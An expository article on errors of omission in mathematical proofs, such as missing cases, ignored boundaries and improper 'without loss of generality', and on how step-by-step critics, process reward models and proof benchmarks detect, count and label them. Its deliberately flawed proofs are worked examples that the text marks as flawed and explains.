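# Missing cases and errors of omission in step-by-step critique of reasoning

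## What is an error of omission, and how do critics check reasoning step by step?

An error of omission occurs when an argument lacks something it needs. An error of commission occurs when an argument states something that is false or does not follow. A proof with the line 7 × 8 = 54 contains an error of commission, and a reader can point to the faulty line. A proof that covers only positive numbers and zero but draws a conclusion about all real numbers contains an error of omission because it leaves out negative numbers, even though every line before the conclusion may be true.

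The distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission now matters in practice because language models write mathematical arguments faster than people can read them, and other language models do part of the checking. A language model that reads a solution and reports its errors is a critic (also called a "verifier" or "judge"). Many critics check a solution one step at a time, where a step is one numbered unit of the text, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. This suits errors of commission, but it is less obvious how a critic should handle an error that consists of something the solution leaves out.

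### A missing case and its twin

Take the claim that n² − 1 is divisible by 3 for every integer n, with this proof:

1. Let n be an integer, and consider the remainder that n leaves on division by 3.
2. If n = 3k + 1 for some integer k, then n² − 1 = 9k² + 6k = 3(3k² + 2k), which is divisible by 3.
3. If n = 3k + 2, then n² − 1 = 9k² + 12k + 3 = 3(3k² + 4k + 1), which is divisible by 3.
4. Therefore n² − 1 is divisible by 3 for every integer n.

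Everything before the conclusion is true, including the algebra in steps 2 and 3, but no step deals with integers of the form 3k. This is a missing case, a possibility that the claim covers but no branch of the argument does. The claim is false for these integers, which are a third of all integers, because n = 3k gives 9k² − 1, one less than a multiple of 3. For example, n = 3 gives 8.

Now suppose the writer had remembered the third case and added the line "if n = 3k, then n² − 1 = 9k² − 1 = 3(3k² − 1)". The cases are complete and the conclusion is still false, but the error is now one of commission, which anyone can find by checking the arithmetic in that line, since 3(3k² − 1) is 9k² − 3, not 9k² − 1.

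Step 4 of the original proof can fairly be called an error of commission, since it does not follow from steps 2 and 3, and this matters to anyone who must attach a first-error label (the number of the earliest wrong step) to the proof. Still, to see that step 4 does not follow, a reader has to notice what steps 2 and 3 left uncovered, and rereading any single step will not reveal it. The distinction between omission and commission concerns what caused the failure, not where it surfaces. The error categories in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, are similar. "Incomplete Argument" covers a proof that omits a necessary case, boundary condition or key derivation, or that stops before reaching its conclusion, while false assertions and botched computations have their own categories.

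The twin of this example is a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every integer n:

1. Let n be an integer, and write n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. If n = 3k + 1, then n − 1 = 3k, so the product is divisible by 3.
3. If n = 3k + 2, then n + 1 = 3(k + 1), so the product is divisible by 3.
4. Therefore n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every integer n.

The four steps again omit the case n = 3k. This time the claim is true, because the factor n is itself 3k, and the repair takes one line. But a reader can't tell from the four steps whether the missing case makes the claim false or only leaves the argument incomplete.

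Euclid omitted a case of this kind in the *Elements*. Proposition 35 of Book III states that when two chords of a circle cross, the lengths of the two pieces of one have the same product as those of the other. His proof covers the case where both chords pass through the centre and the case where neither does, but not the case where only one does. The theorem is still true in that case. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a computer formalization of Euclid's proofs, points out the omission and adds the missing case. It marks 17 gaps of this general kind in Book III, with the caveat that what counts as a gap is subjective.

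### Harmless compression

Judging omissions is subjective because no readable proof contains every step. Step 2 of the running example skips the expansion (3k + 1)² = 9k² + 6k + 1. This is harmless compression, meaning that a competent reader can supply the missing step without changing the argument. Mathematicians leave such gaps on purpose. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that refereeing limits certain intentional gaps in published proofs but does not eliminate intentional gaps altogether. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) describes such gaps as generally innocuous, with some controversial borderline cases.

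Restoring the skipped expansion leaves the argument the same, only a little longer, but restoring the skipped case takes new work that could show the claim is false. The case holds for n³ − n and fails for n² − 1. A reader who accepts the omission for n³ − n because such cases usually work out would have to accept it for n² − 1 as well.

That test still leaves room for dispute because, as the philosopher Hamami explains in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, a gap exists only relative to some standard of valid inference. If the standard requires the author to write out a formal derivation for every inference, nearly every ordinary proof is full of gaps. If it requires only that a formal derivation exists, a "proof" that jumps from the axioms to a deep theorem has no gap, provided the theorem is provable. On that lenient standard, the twin and the bare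 sentence "n³ − n is divisible by 3" would both be flawless. A middle standard, which requires that the derivation be routine to supply, is closer to what mathematicians mean, but Hamami finds that nobody has defined "routine" precisely.

The kind of gap also depends on the writer's state of mind. Hamami borrows the philosopher Don Fallis's notion of an enthymematic gap, where the author has the full argument in mind but leaves out a part that readers can easily reconstruct. Fallis contrasts this with an inferential gap, where what the author has in mind is not a proof. The gap in the twin is enthymematic if its writer checked n = 3k and thought it too easy to mention, and inferential if the case never occurred to them, but the text is the same either way. A reader can often guess which it was, or ask, when the writer is a human colleague, but the guess is less reliable with a model's output.

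People who build critics must decide which omissions to tell them to report, and their instructions differ. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tell their error-finding model to ignore routine algebra that a competent reader can fill in mechanically, but to report a case analysis that omits a required case. The twin fits both descriptions, although other lines in the same prompt favour reporting it. A prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which grades whether a proof is complete, is more lenient and excuses a missed edge case that is easy to prove or disprove. The twin might pass under that rule, but only if a third of the integers counts as an edge case. However, when a model calls a step trivial and the step is not immediately obvious, the same prompt requires the grader to assume that the model cannot derive it.

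### Why anyone checks the steps

The easiest way to check a solution with a short final answer is to compare that answer with a known one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this check misses faulty reasoning. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise read model-written solutions and marked the earliest faulty step, if there was one. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. The models that wrote those solutions are long out of date, so the rates may not hold for current models, but the results show that a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Proofs cannot be checked this way, because the problem already gives the conclusion.

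Someone has to read the argument, and reading is slow. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired experts to grade 200 model-written solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, step by step. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, attack the release as pollution of the literature. At Hard2Verify's average grading pace, reading all 722 manuscripts once would take more than 1,000 hours, and research manuscripts are harder to read than Olympiad solutions.

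Critics can already do some of this reading. Nie and colleagues ran their critic on 11 OpenAI preprints and found nontrivial mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. He also reports that, of 656 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv before August 2026, 5.95% had a counterexample serious enough that a central claim needed reworking, compared with 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. The drop is what one would expect if checking drafts this way works, though the later figure represents only two papers.

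Checking step by step also seems to catch errors that a single overall verdict misses. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a small comparison on 21 expert-checked proofs. A model judging each proof as a whole found the error in 8 of the 10 invalid ones. A step-level procedure rejected all 10 but failed to verify 3 valid proofs. The errors that the overall judgement missed were false mathematics inside a rigorous-looking structure. These are errors of commission, so the result is little evidence about whether step-level checking catches missing cases.

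### Critics and process reward models

The simplest critic is a general-purpose language model with a prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave the model a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs, and asked for the number of the earliest wrong paragraph, or −1 if all were right. Some solutions were broken into fragments and others were written in dense blocks, so they had another model redo the paragraph breaks to make each paragraph roughly one complete piece of reasoning. Pandit and colleagues also tried asking for a yes or no on every step, with the first "no" marking the earliest error.

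A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained to give each step of a solution a score for correctness or promise. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the basic version as

r_t = σ(f_θ(x, s_{1:t})),

where x is the problem, s_{1:t} is the solution up to and including step t, f_θ is the trained network, and σ squeezes its output into a number between 0 and 1. To turn scores into an error report, one picks a threshold and takes the first step that falls below it. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes variants that write text instead. One gives a verdict of correct or incorrect for each step, and another writes out its reasons before each verdict. Both differ from an outcome reward model, which says only whether the final answer is right.

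The meaning of a PRM's score depends on its training labels. Human annotators can mark steps as right or wrong. A cheaper method, which Zheng and colleagues criticize, labels a step by estimating how often a model continuing from it reaches the correct final answer. An incorrect step can score well on this measure, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and this adds errors to the labels.

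Under the formula, the score at step t depends only on what the writer has put down so far. After step 3 of the twin, nothing has gone wrong, since the writer could still turn to n = 3k. The omission occurs only at step 4, which declares the argument complete without that case. A PRM that gives high scores to steps 1 to 3 is therefore behaving correctly, and whether it detects the omission depends on how it scores step 4, where the conclusion is a true statement.

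### Scoring a critic

A critic can err by passing a flawed solution, which is a false acceptance, or by failing a sound one, which is a false rejection. These names are clearer than "false positive", which means a false acceptance if sound solutions are the positive class, as they are for Nie and colleagues, but a false rejection if detected errors are. Pandit and colleagues describe a false acceptance much like the one a critic might make in the running example. A model wrote a proof by cases for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, but covered only the case where a certain integer m is odd. The critic model, Seed-OSS-36B, passed the step, although human annotators had noted that the case where m is even was missing.

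Plain accuracy hides this behaviour, so both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use balanced F1, the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on correct items (a) and its accuracy on incorrect ones (b):

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Suppose a test set holds 900 sound solutions and 100 flawed ones, and a critic accepts 882 of the sound solutions and rejects 2 of the flawed ones. Then a = 0.98 and b = 0.02. Accuracy is 88.4% and the ordinary average of a and b is 50%, but balanced F1 is only 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 1.00, or about 4%.

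On the task of naming the first wrong step in Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was right on 97.62% of the correct solutions and 1.27% of the incorrect ones, for a balanced F1 of 2.50%. On a flawed solution, the critic earns credit only for the right step number, so the 1.27% score doesn't distinguish solutions it accepted from solutions where it blamed the wrong step. When the same model labelled every step instead, it found at least one fault in 16.46% of the flawed solutions, so it still wrongly accepted more than 80% of them.

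Balanced F1 treats the two directions alike, which not every user wants. Nie and colleagues consider the search for solutions to hard open problems, where sound candidates are rare and it is important not to discard one. They cap the false rejection rate and then reject as many flawed candidates as possible. If 5% of candidates are sound, an expert without a filter reads 20 candidates for each sound one. By their formula, a critic that rejects 80% of the flawed candidates and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones reduces that to 5.

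All of these numbers depend on someone having already sorted the solutions into sound and flawed. Whether the twin is sound depends on the standard of proof, so the same verdict from the same critic could count as a correct rejection in one benchmark and a false rejection in another. Even where the standard is clear, annotators can miss an omission. When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, they moved five solutions from valid to invalid. Four contained a false step. The fifth left out the entire upper-bound half of its proof, which takes up more than a page in the official solution, yet the original annotators had marked every step correct.

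## What kinds of omission are there, and how common are they in model-written proofs?

The most obvious omission is a missing case, but an argument can also skip an endpoint, a symmetry check, a second solution or the possibility that a divisor is zero. Each omission fails to meet a proof obligation, a statement that the argument must establish to prove its claim, whether or not the text mentions it. In the proof about n² − 1, the unmet obligation was that the listed remainders, 1 and 2, cover every integer.

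### Incomplete case analysis

Here is a proof that x² ≥ x for every real number x:

1. If x ≥ 1, then multiplying this inequality by the positive number x gives x² ≥ x.
2. If x ≤ 0, then x² ≥ 0 ≥ x.
3. Therefore x² ≥ x for every real number x.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct, but neither covers the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and the claim is false for all of them. For example, x = 1/2 gives x² = 1/4.

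The skipped obligation is exhaustiveness, the property that the listed cases together cover everything the claim is about. If D is the set of objects in the claim and C₁, …, C_k are the sets that the k branches deal with, exhaustiveness is the condition

D ⊆ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ C_k.

In the example, D is the whole real line, but the union is only (−∞, 0] ∪ [1, ∞). The writer has to add a branch for the gap, (0, 1). Here the new branch shows that the claim is false, so the writer also has to restrict the claim to numbers outside the gap.

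Exhaustiveness depends on D as much as on the branches. If the claim were about integers instead of real numbers, the same three steps would form a complete proof, because no integer lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The condition allows cases to overlap. A proof that splits into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 covers zero twice, which is harmless. Overlap matters only when a proof adds up the sizes of its cases, because it then counts some objects more than once.

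Models often skip a case without listing any cases. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a proof of a standard theorem about circles by o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. A, B and C are three points on a circle with centre O, and C is on the same side of the line AB as O. The task is to prove that angle ACB is half of angle AOB. The model draws the radius OC, which creates two isosceles triangles, calls their base angles x and y, and writes ∠ACB = x + y. That equation holds when O lies inside angle ACB. When O lies outside it, the angle is |x − y|, and the proof does not cover this position, though the theorem still holds. The omission makes the proof's equation false for some positions of C, whereas every line before the conclusion in the proof about x² ≥ x is true.

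### Ignored boundary

Suppose the task is to find the maximum of f(x) = x³ − 3x on the interval [−2, 3].

1. The derivative is f′(x) = 3x² − 3, which is zero at x = −1 and x = 1.
2. The values there are f(−1) = 2 and f(1) = −2.
3. Therefore the maximum is 2.

The maximum is 18, at x = 3. A differentiable function on a closed interval takes its maximum either at an interior point where the derivative is zero or at an endpoint, so the argument had to show that neither endpoint gives more than 2. The omission can be fixed by computing f(−2) = −2 and f(3) = 18.

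An ignored boundary is also a missing case, because the argument never considers that the maximum may be at an endpoint. The reader can usually find the points to check in the problem statement, here the endpoints of [−2, 3], but has to work out which numbers a case analysis left out. As with the integers above, the same incomplete argument can also give the right answer by luck, as it does on [−2, 2], where the maximum is 2 because f(2) = 2.

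Ignoring a boundary can also produce a false statement in the middle of a proof. Guo and colleagues give an example from the model DeepSeek-R1. The problem is to prove that the integral of |f″/f| from 0 to 1 is at least 4, where f is a smooth function that is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The model's proof includes the false claim that this integral is at least the integral of (f′/f)². Checking the endpoints is enough to find the error, because f′/f is unbounded near 0 and 1, where f is zero. For f(x) = sin(πx), the first integral is π², or about 9.9, and the second is infinite.

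### Unchecked division

Someone solving x² = x over the real numbers might write, "Dividing both sides by x gives x = 1, so the only solution is 1." Dividing by x requires x ≠ 0, which the writer has not shown, and the step loses the solution x = 0. The writer could treat x = 0 separately before dividing, or avoid the division by rewriting the equation as x(x − 1) = 0, which gives both solutions.

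Cancelling a factor without checking that it is nonzero can lose a solution or, worse, lead to a false conclusion. A well-known trick "proof" starts from two equal nonzero numbers a and b, derives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b), and cancels a − b, which is zero, to get a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, and so 2 = 1.

Unchecked division is one case of a broader error, applying a rule without checking that its conditions hold. Another is differentiating a function known only to be continuous. A third is exchanging a limit with an infinite sum without justification, which DeepSeek-R1 does in one of the proofs that Guo and colleagues reproduce.

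### Improper "without loss of generality"

The phrase "without loss of generality" announces that a proof will treat only some of the objects in the claim, and that this is enough. It usually rests on a symmetry. Harrison (2009), in *Without Loss of Generality*, set out the rule formally so that a computer could check such arguments. Call the convenient objects "nice", and let P(x) be the statement that the claim holds for x. Proving P for the nice objects is enough if two conditions hold:

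- Reach: for every object x, some allowed transformation f turns x into a nice object f(x).
- Transfer: whenever f is an allowed transformation, P(f(x)) implies P(x).

The justification is that for any x, by reach, there is some f for which f(x) is nice. P(f(x)) therefore holds, and by transfer so does P(x). Harrison states transfer as an equivalence between P(f(x)) and P(x), but the argument needs only the direction from P(f(x)) to P(x).

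His main example of a sound use is Schur's inequality. For nonnegative numbers a, b, c and any integer k ≥ 0, it states that

a^k(a − b)(a − c) + b^k(b − a)(b − c) + c^k(c − a)(c − b) ≥ 0.

A typical proof begins by assuming a ≤ b ≤ c. Exchanging any two letters only rearranges the sum, so a proof for one order of the letters transfers to all six. Any triple is in increasing order under one of the six, so the assumption reaches every case. To apply the rule to three numbers, Harrison only has to check two exchanges, of the first pair and the last pair, because repeating these produces all six orders.

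Now take a faulty proof that (a − b)(b − c)(a − c) ≥ 0 for all real numbers a, b and c:

1. Replacing a, b, c by b, c, a leaves the product unchanged.
2. So we may assume without loss of generality that a ≥ b ≥ c.
3. All three factors are then nonnegative, and so is their product.
4. Therefore the inequality holds for all real a, b and c.

Step 1 is true because the replacement gives (b − c)(c − a)(b − a), where the two sign changes cancel. Step 3 is also true. But the triple (1, 2, 0) gives (−1)(2)(1) = −2.

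The error is in step 2, which needs more symmetry than step 1 provides. If the allowed transformations are the rotations of the letters, transfer holds but reach fails. Rotating (1, 2, 0) gives (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), and none of the three is in decreasing order. If exchanges are also allowed, reach holds but transfer fails, because exchanging two letters flips the sign of the product. No choice of transformations satisfies both conditions, because the claim is false for three of the six possible orders of three different numbers.

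Rotation does justify the weaker assumption that a is the largest of the three. The repaired proof then needs one case for b ≥ c and another for c ≥ b. The product is negative when a > c > b, so checking the second case shows that the claim is false. For a true inequality with only rotational symmetry, the second case would need its own proof.

The same mistake can occur in geometry. The cross product of two vectors keeps its form under rotations, but Harrison notes that a reflection can change its sign. In a proof about cross products, one can therefore rotate a vector into a convenient direction, but reflecting it requires accounting for the possible sign change.

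Checking the symmetry behind a "without loss of generality" assumption can take a lot of work. Harrison quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who needed nearly a hundred lemmas in one formal project to show that its symmetries preserved all the relevant structures. Ordinary proofs omit most of this work, usually harmlessly. Harrison also notes that writers occasionally use the phrase to set aside cases that are trivial for some other reason, so a critic can't tell from the phrase alone what the writer needs to prove. *Wlog* (Unruh, 2024) adds a command to the proof checker Isabelle that allows such an assumption only if the user proves that it loses no generality.

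### Overlooked solutions

The last kind arises when the task is to find every solution, such as all pairs of integers with xy = x + y.

1. Rewrite the equation as (x − 1)(y − 1) = 1.
2. Hence x − 1 = 1 and y − 1 = 1.
3. The only solution is (2, 2).

The pair (2, 2) does satisfy the equation, since both sides equal 4. But 1 is also (−1)(−1), which gives a second solution, (0, 0). The only ways to write 1 as a product of two integers are 1·1 and (−1)(−1), so listing both fixes the omission and gives the full answer, (2, 2) and (0, 0).

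To find all solutions, a proof must show that each listed pair works and that no other pair does. Substituting the answer back into the equation, the most natural check, tests only the listed pairs. If the problem had been restricted to positive integers, (2, 2) would have been the complete answer and step 2 would have been valid, because neither x − 1 nor y − 1 could be negative.

This kind overlaps with the others. The argument about x² = x also misses a solution because it divides by x without checking that x is nonzero.

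### How much text there is to point at

These omissions differ in what they leave for a critic to quote. The table orders the five examples from the most to the least.

| Kind | Example | Text to point at |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked division | x² = x | The division itself, which is invalid when x = 0 |
| Improper "without loss of generality" | (a − b)(b − c)(a − c) ≥ 0 | The announced assumption, though a critic has to work out the symmetries to judge it |
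| Overlooked solutions | xy = x + y | The step from the factored equation to x − 1 = y − 1 = 1, if the writer shows it |
| Ignored boundary | Maximum on [−2, 3] | The conclusion, plus an interval in the problem that indicates which points to test |
| Incomplete case analysis | x² ≥ x | The conclusion alone |

A critic that checks whether each line is allowed has a fair chance of catching an unchecked division by x, because that line is allowed only if x is not zero. When a proof is missing a branch, every line before the conclusion passes this check, and checking the conclusion means going back over the whole argument.

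The order isn't fixed, because the wording of a proof matters as well as the kind of omission. A step-by-step critic has less to find when the writer shows less work. The circle proof by o4-mini lacks a case but contains an equation that a critic can challenge. Someone could instead answer the problem about xy = x + y with "x = y = 2 works, because both sides equal 4, so the solution is (2, 2)". This answer misses the same pair as before, but it leaves out the questionable factoring step, so a critic can challenge only the conclusion.

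### How often judges report them

Three studies come close to counting these omissions in model-written proofs, though each uses its own categories. Guo and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. Their RFMDataset contains 200 proof problems, with 52 at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. Ten reasoning models from late 2024 to mid-2025 each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 2,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro then passed or failed each proof and marked every error category that applied, failing 1,418 proofs in all. Guo and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5 as the judge.

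The table gives the categories closest to the five kinds, with the share of failed proofs that received each label, averaged over the ten models.

| Category | What it covers | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Division | Cases that miss a possibility, or overlap | 1% | 4% |
| Boundary Neglect | Ignored edge cases, endpoints or limiting situations | 7% | 13% |
| Over Generalization | A universal conclusion from a few special cases | 7% | 16% |
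| Hidden Assumption | A theorem or operation used without establishing its conditions | 28% | 65% |
| Incomplete Proof | An essential component left out, or an unfinished proof | 54% | 74% |

"Wrong Division" refers to dividing a problem into cases, not to dividing by zero. Dividing without checking that the divisor is nonzero fits best under "Hidden Assumption", although one example of another category, "Invalid Construction", is a function defined as 1/x on all real numbers with no mention of x = 0. Improper uses of "without loss of generality" have no category of their own.

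The first row may understate how often models miss a case, because a proof that omits one could just as well be classified as an incomplete proof, an overgeneralization or a hidden assumption. The "Incomplete Argument" category in AdvancedMathBench is similarly broad. The definition of "Wrong Division" is also too wide in one respect, since it includes overlapping cases, which are usually harmless.

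GPT-5 also assigns more labels than Gemini. Adding up the average shares for all eleven categories gives about 3.2 labels per failed proof from GPT-5 and 2.0 from Gemini. The same four categories lead for both judges, so Guo and colleagues' description of the two distributions as highly consistent is fair for the ranking but not for the levels. One judge found hidden assumptions in 28% of failed proofs, and the other found them in 65%.

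Human checks don't settle which judge is closer. The research team graded 240 of the proofs themselves, and their verdicts agreed closely with Gemini's (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But this comparison covered only pass or fail, not the categories. The published examples give some reason to doubt the category labels:

- DeepSeek-R1 had to prove an inequality between integrals of two functions f and g, and compared their values at each point x, with one case for g(x) ≤ x and another for g(x) > x. The annotation calls this a wrong division, on the grounds that g may be above x in some places and below it in others. For a comparison made one point at a time, however, the two cases are exhaustive. The actual error is an error of commission in the second case, where the model states that f(x) + g(x) is at least 1. This is false if, say, f(x) = x = 0.1 and g(x) = 0.2.
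- o4-mini had to prove that the base angles of an isosceles trapezoid are equal, and dropped perpendiculars onto the base AB to form two right triangles. The annotation reports a neglected boundary, the rectangle, where these triangles collapse. But the problem defines an isosceles trapezoid by its two equal non-parallel sides, which rules out rectangles. The proof does miss a case, just not that one. If AB is the shorter base, the perpendiculars land outside it, and the angle in each right triangle is 180° minus the base angle. The annotation does not mention this.

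Guo and colleagues describe Gemini as mostly accurate but too strict. In their example, it rejected a proof of the test for divisibility by 11 as incomplete because the proof used standard rules of modular arithmetic that the problem had not listed. The judge counted harmless compression as an omission.

Neglected boundaries accounted for 12% of failed proofs on the easiest problems and 7% at each of the three harder levels. Stronger models didn't clearly have a smaller share. The shares for the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best overall scores, were 12% and 4%, but these represent only about ten proofs and three proofs, so the gap could easily be chance.

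*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the three collections, contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems, written by six models from 2025. Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their national selection, marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. They marked 43% correct, but the paper gives no count of missing cases. For part of the collection, o4-mini also wrote notes on possible problems to speed up the grading, and "Missing Edge Cases" was one of the seven categories it could use. The model was told to report anything it was unsure about, so a tally of its notes would not measure how often cases were really missing.

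The grading rule also hides some omissions. A proof counts as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, and it loses about one point for missing an edge case that is easy to prove or disprove. An unknown number of the proofs marked correct therefore have a missing case. Judges can also miss serious omissions. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and Dekoninck and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to errors that one judge overlooked. Since the judges wrote down their reasons, someone could still count the missing cases in the rejected proofs by hand.

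One proof in the corpus has an extreme omission. Asked to prove a statement about all acute-angled triangles, Grok 3 Mini considered the equilateral triangle, cited calculations for specific triangles such as the one with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 2), and concluded that the statement held in general. Acute-angled triangles come in infinitely many shapes, and the model checked only a handful. Dekoninck and colleagues call this overgeneralization and report that models do it often.

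*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and does count missing edge cases. Its benchmark has 34 tasks from 11 robotics papers. Each task describes a method for planning a robot's route and asks for a proof that the route is always within a certain factor of the best possible one. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5, released between November 2025 and February 2026. They attempted every task with four levels of help, with and without a general template for step-by-step reasoning at each level. GPT-5.2 compared the proofs with the published ones and classified the errors, and human researchers checked its work.

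This table shows the number of missing edge cases in each run, for all four models together. Each run consists of 136 attempts.

| Help given to the models | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 25 |
| Key lemmas from the paper | 19 | 27 |
| The correct multiple | 32 | 37 |
| Both | 29 | 17 |

Yang and colleagues found 210 missing edge cases, about a tenth of all the logical errors. The reasoning template made no overall difference, with 104 missing edge cases without it and 106 with it. Unsupported inferences, where a stated reason is not enough for the conclusion drawn from it, were far more common, with 1,173 cases.

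These two categories overlap, however. A conclusion that holds only in the cases already treated is also an inference without enough support, like step 4 of the proof about n² − 1. The subtypes of logical error add up to more than the printed totals, so some errors seem to have received more than one label. Other omissions fall under the remaining categories. Yang and colleagues classify a model's unjustified assumption that distances obey the triangle inequality as oversimplification, whereas Guo and colleagues would call it a hidden assumption. Another category includes both leaving out a given constraint, which is an omission, and contradicting it, which is a false statement.

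The figures from the two studies that report them are at least compatible. Missing cases and neglected boundaries together affect at most 8% of the failed proofs in RFMDataset under Gemini's labels, and at most 17% under GPT-5's. In the path-planning run with no help and no template, 115 attempts were unsuccessful, so the 24 missing edge cases can affect at most 21% of them.

Language models assigned all of these labels, which is a problem when the question is what language models overlook. A judge that doesn't notice a missing case will either pass the proof, which removes it from the count, or fail it for some other reason. Models also sometimes graded their own proofs, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested for this judged their own proofs less accurately than those of others. Missed omissions make the counts too low, while mistakes like the one about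 the rectangle make them too high, and neither study measured how often either happens.

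## Where does a first-error label go when a case is missing?

A first-error label gives the number of the earliest wrong step, but a missing case has no step of its own. The annotator has to pick an existing step to represent the omission or record that every step is correct. The choice matters because benchmarks then compare each critic's answer with that single label.

### The task and its history

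Zheng and colleagues gave the task its usual form in ProcessBench. For a solution with steps s₀, s₁, …, s_{n−1}, the critic must output a single number

i ∈ {−1, 0, 1, …, n − 1}.

As before, −1 means no error. Positions start at 0, so steps 1 to 4 of the running example (the proof about n² − 1 that skips n = 3k) have positions 0 to 3.

The annotators worked from a list of four types of error: wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and "completeness errors", which are missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect the solution's validity. A missing case fits the last type, but the definition doesn't specify which step to mark as wrong. The annotators also did not record which type of error they found, so readers can't tell from the labels alone how many mark omissions.

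Labelling stops at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a step gives x = 2 when the right value is 3, the algebra after it may be valid and still give a wrong result. A missing case doesn't cause this problem, because the writer can still treat the other cases correctly.

The practice of stopping at the first error comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). This OpenAI paper compared reward models trained using only final answers with reward models trained using labels for each step. Human labellers rated steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Their ratings became PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. In the second phase of labelling, which supplied about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first negative step in a solution.

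Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. The first is that it makes the comparison between the two kinds of training data fairer. For a flawed solution, both kinds reveal that a mistake exists, and step labels up to the first mistake add only its location. Labels beyond that point would have given step-by-step training a further advantage. The second reason is that it limits the labelling work. Without an easily checked final answer, they argue, judging whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake anyway. That is true only if every flawed solution contains a flawed step, so it holds for omissions only if labellers agree to blame some step for what is missing.

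OpenAI published the instructions it gave the labellers, and they deal with this directly. Labellers had to treat the line beginning "Answer:" as the end of the solution, check there whether the solution was complete, and mark that line as bad if it was not. One example concerns the equation x² + x = 0:

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0. (Good.)
2. If x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0. (Good, or perhaps only okay.)
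3. Answer: x = −1. (Bad, because the case x = 0 is missing.)

Another example turns the same equation into a proof, apparently that its solutions are integers. The writer finds −1, notes that it is an integer and ends with "QED". The conclusion is true, since 0 is also an integer, but the "QED" is bad because the writer never considered x = 0. One more sentence about x = 0 would make every line good. The proof about n³ − n, the twin of the running example, also has a true claim, a missing case and a one-line repair. OpenAI's labellers would have marked its last step as bad.

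But PRM800K probably contains few solutions like the twin. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that their latest PRM rated highly but that had reached a wrong final answer. Only 13% of the solutions in the second phase had a correct final answer, so labellers would seldom have seen a solution that missed a case and still got the answer right.

An older definition puts the label on the same step. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), Uesato and colleagues (2022) counted a step as a significant error if its reasoning was incorrect, or if it made the correct solution unreachable without revising that step. In the running example, the writer can still add the case n = 3k after step 3 without changing the first three steps, so only step 4 has to change.

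### Four candidate labels

Despite this history, a careful reader of the running example could defend more than one label.

Step 1 only introduces the remainder as the thing to consider, which is not false. A critic that checks exhaustiveness might still report the problem there, because that is where the case split begins. If step 1 had read "n leaves remainder 1 or 2", it would have been false and the obvious first error. Those few extra words would move the label from step 4 to step 1, although the same case is missing in both versions.

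Step 3 is a candidate for the label because it is the last case given, and the missing case belongs right after it. The objection is that step 3 handles n = 3k + 2 correctly and completely, and nothing in it implies that the list has ended.

Step 4 is the first step that goes beyond what the writer has shown, and it is the best choice here because it is also false. However, the label "4" gives little information about the error. A conclusion that misquoted the claim would get the same label, and someone reading only the label would not learn that n = 3k is the problem.

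The label −1 is hard to defend for the running example, since the claim is false, but it is plausible for the twin. Every sentence of the twin is true, and under the ProcessBench definition a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Someone could reasonably hold that a one-line gap in the proof of a true claim does not affect validity. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for people who grade model-written proofs, is as lenient about easy edge cases as the Open Proof Corpus's grading rule. The twin might pass under that rule, but OpenAI's labellers would have failed it.

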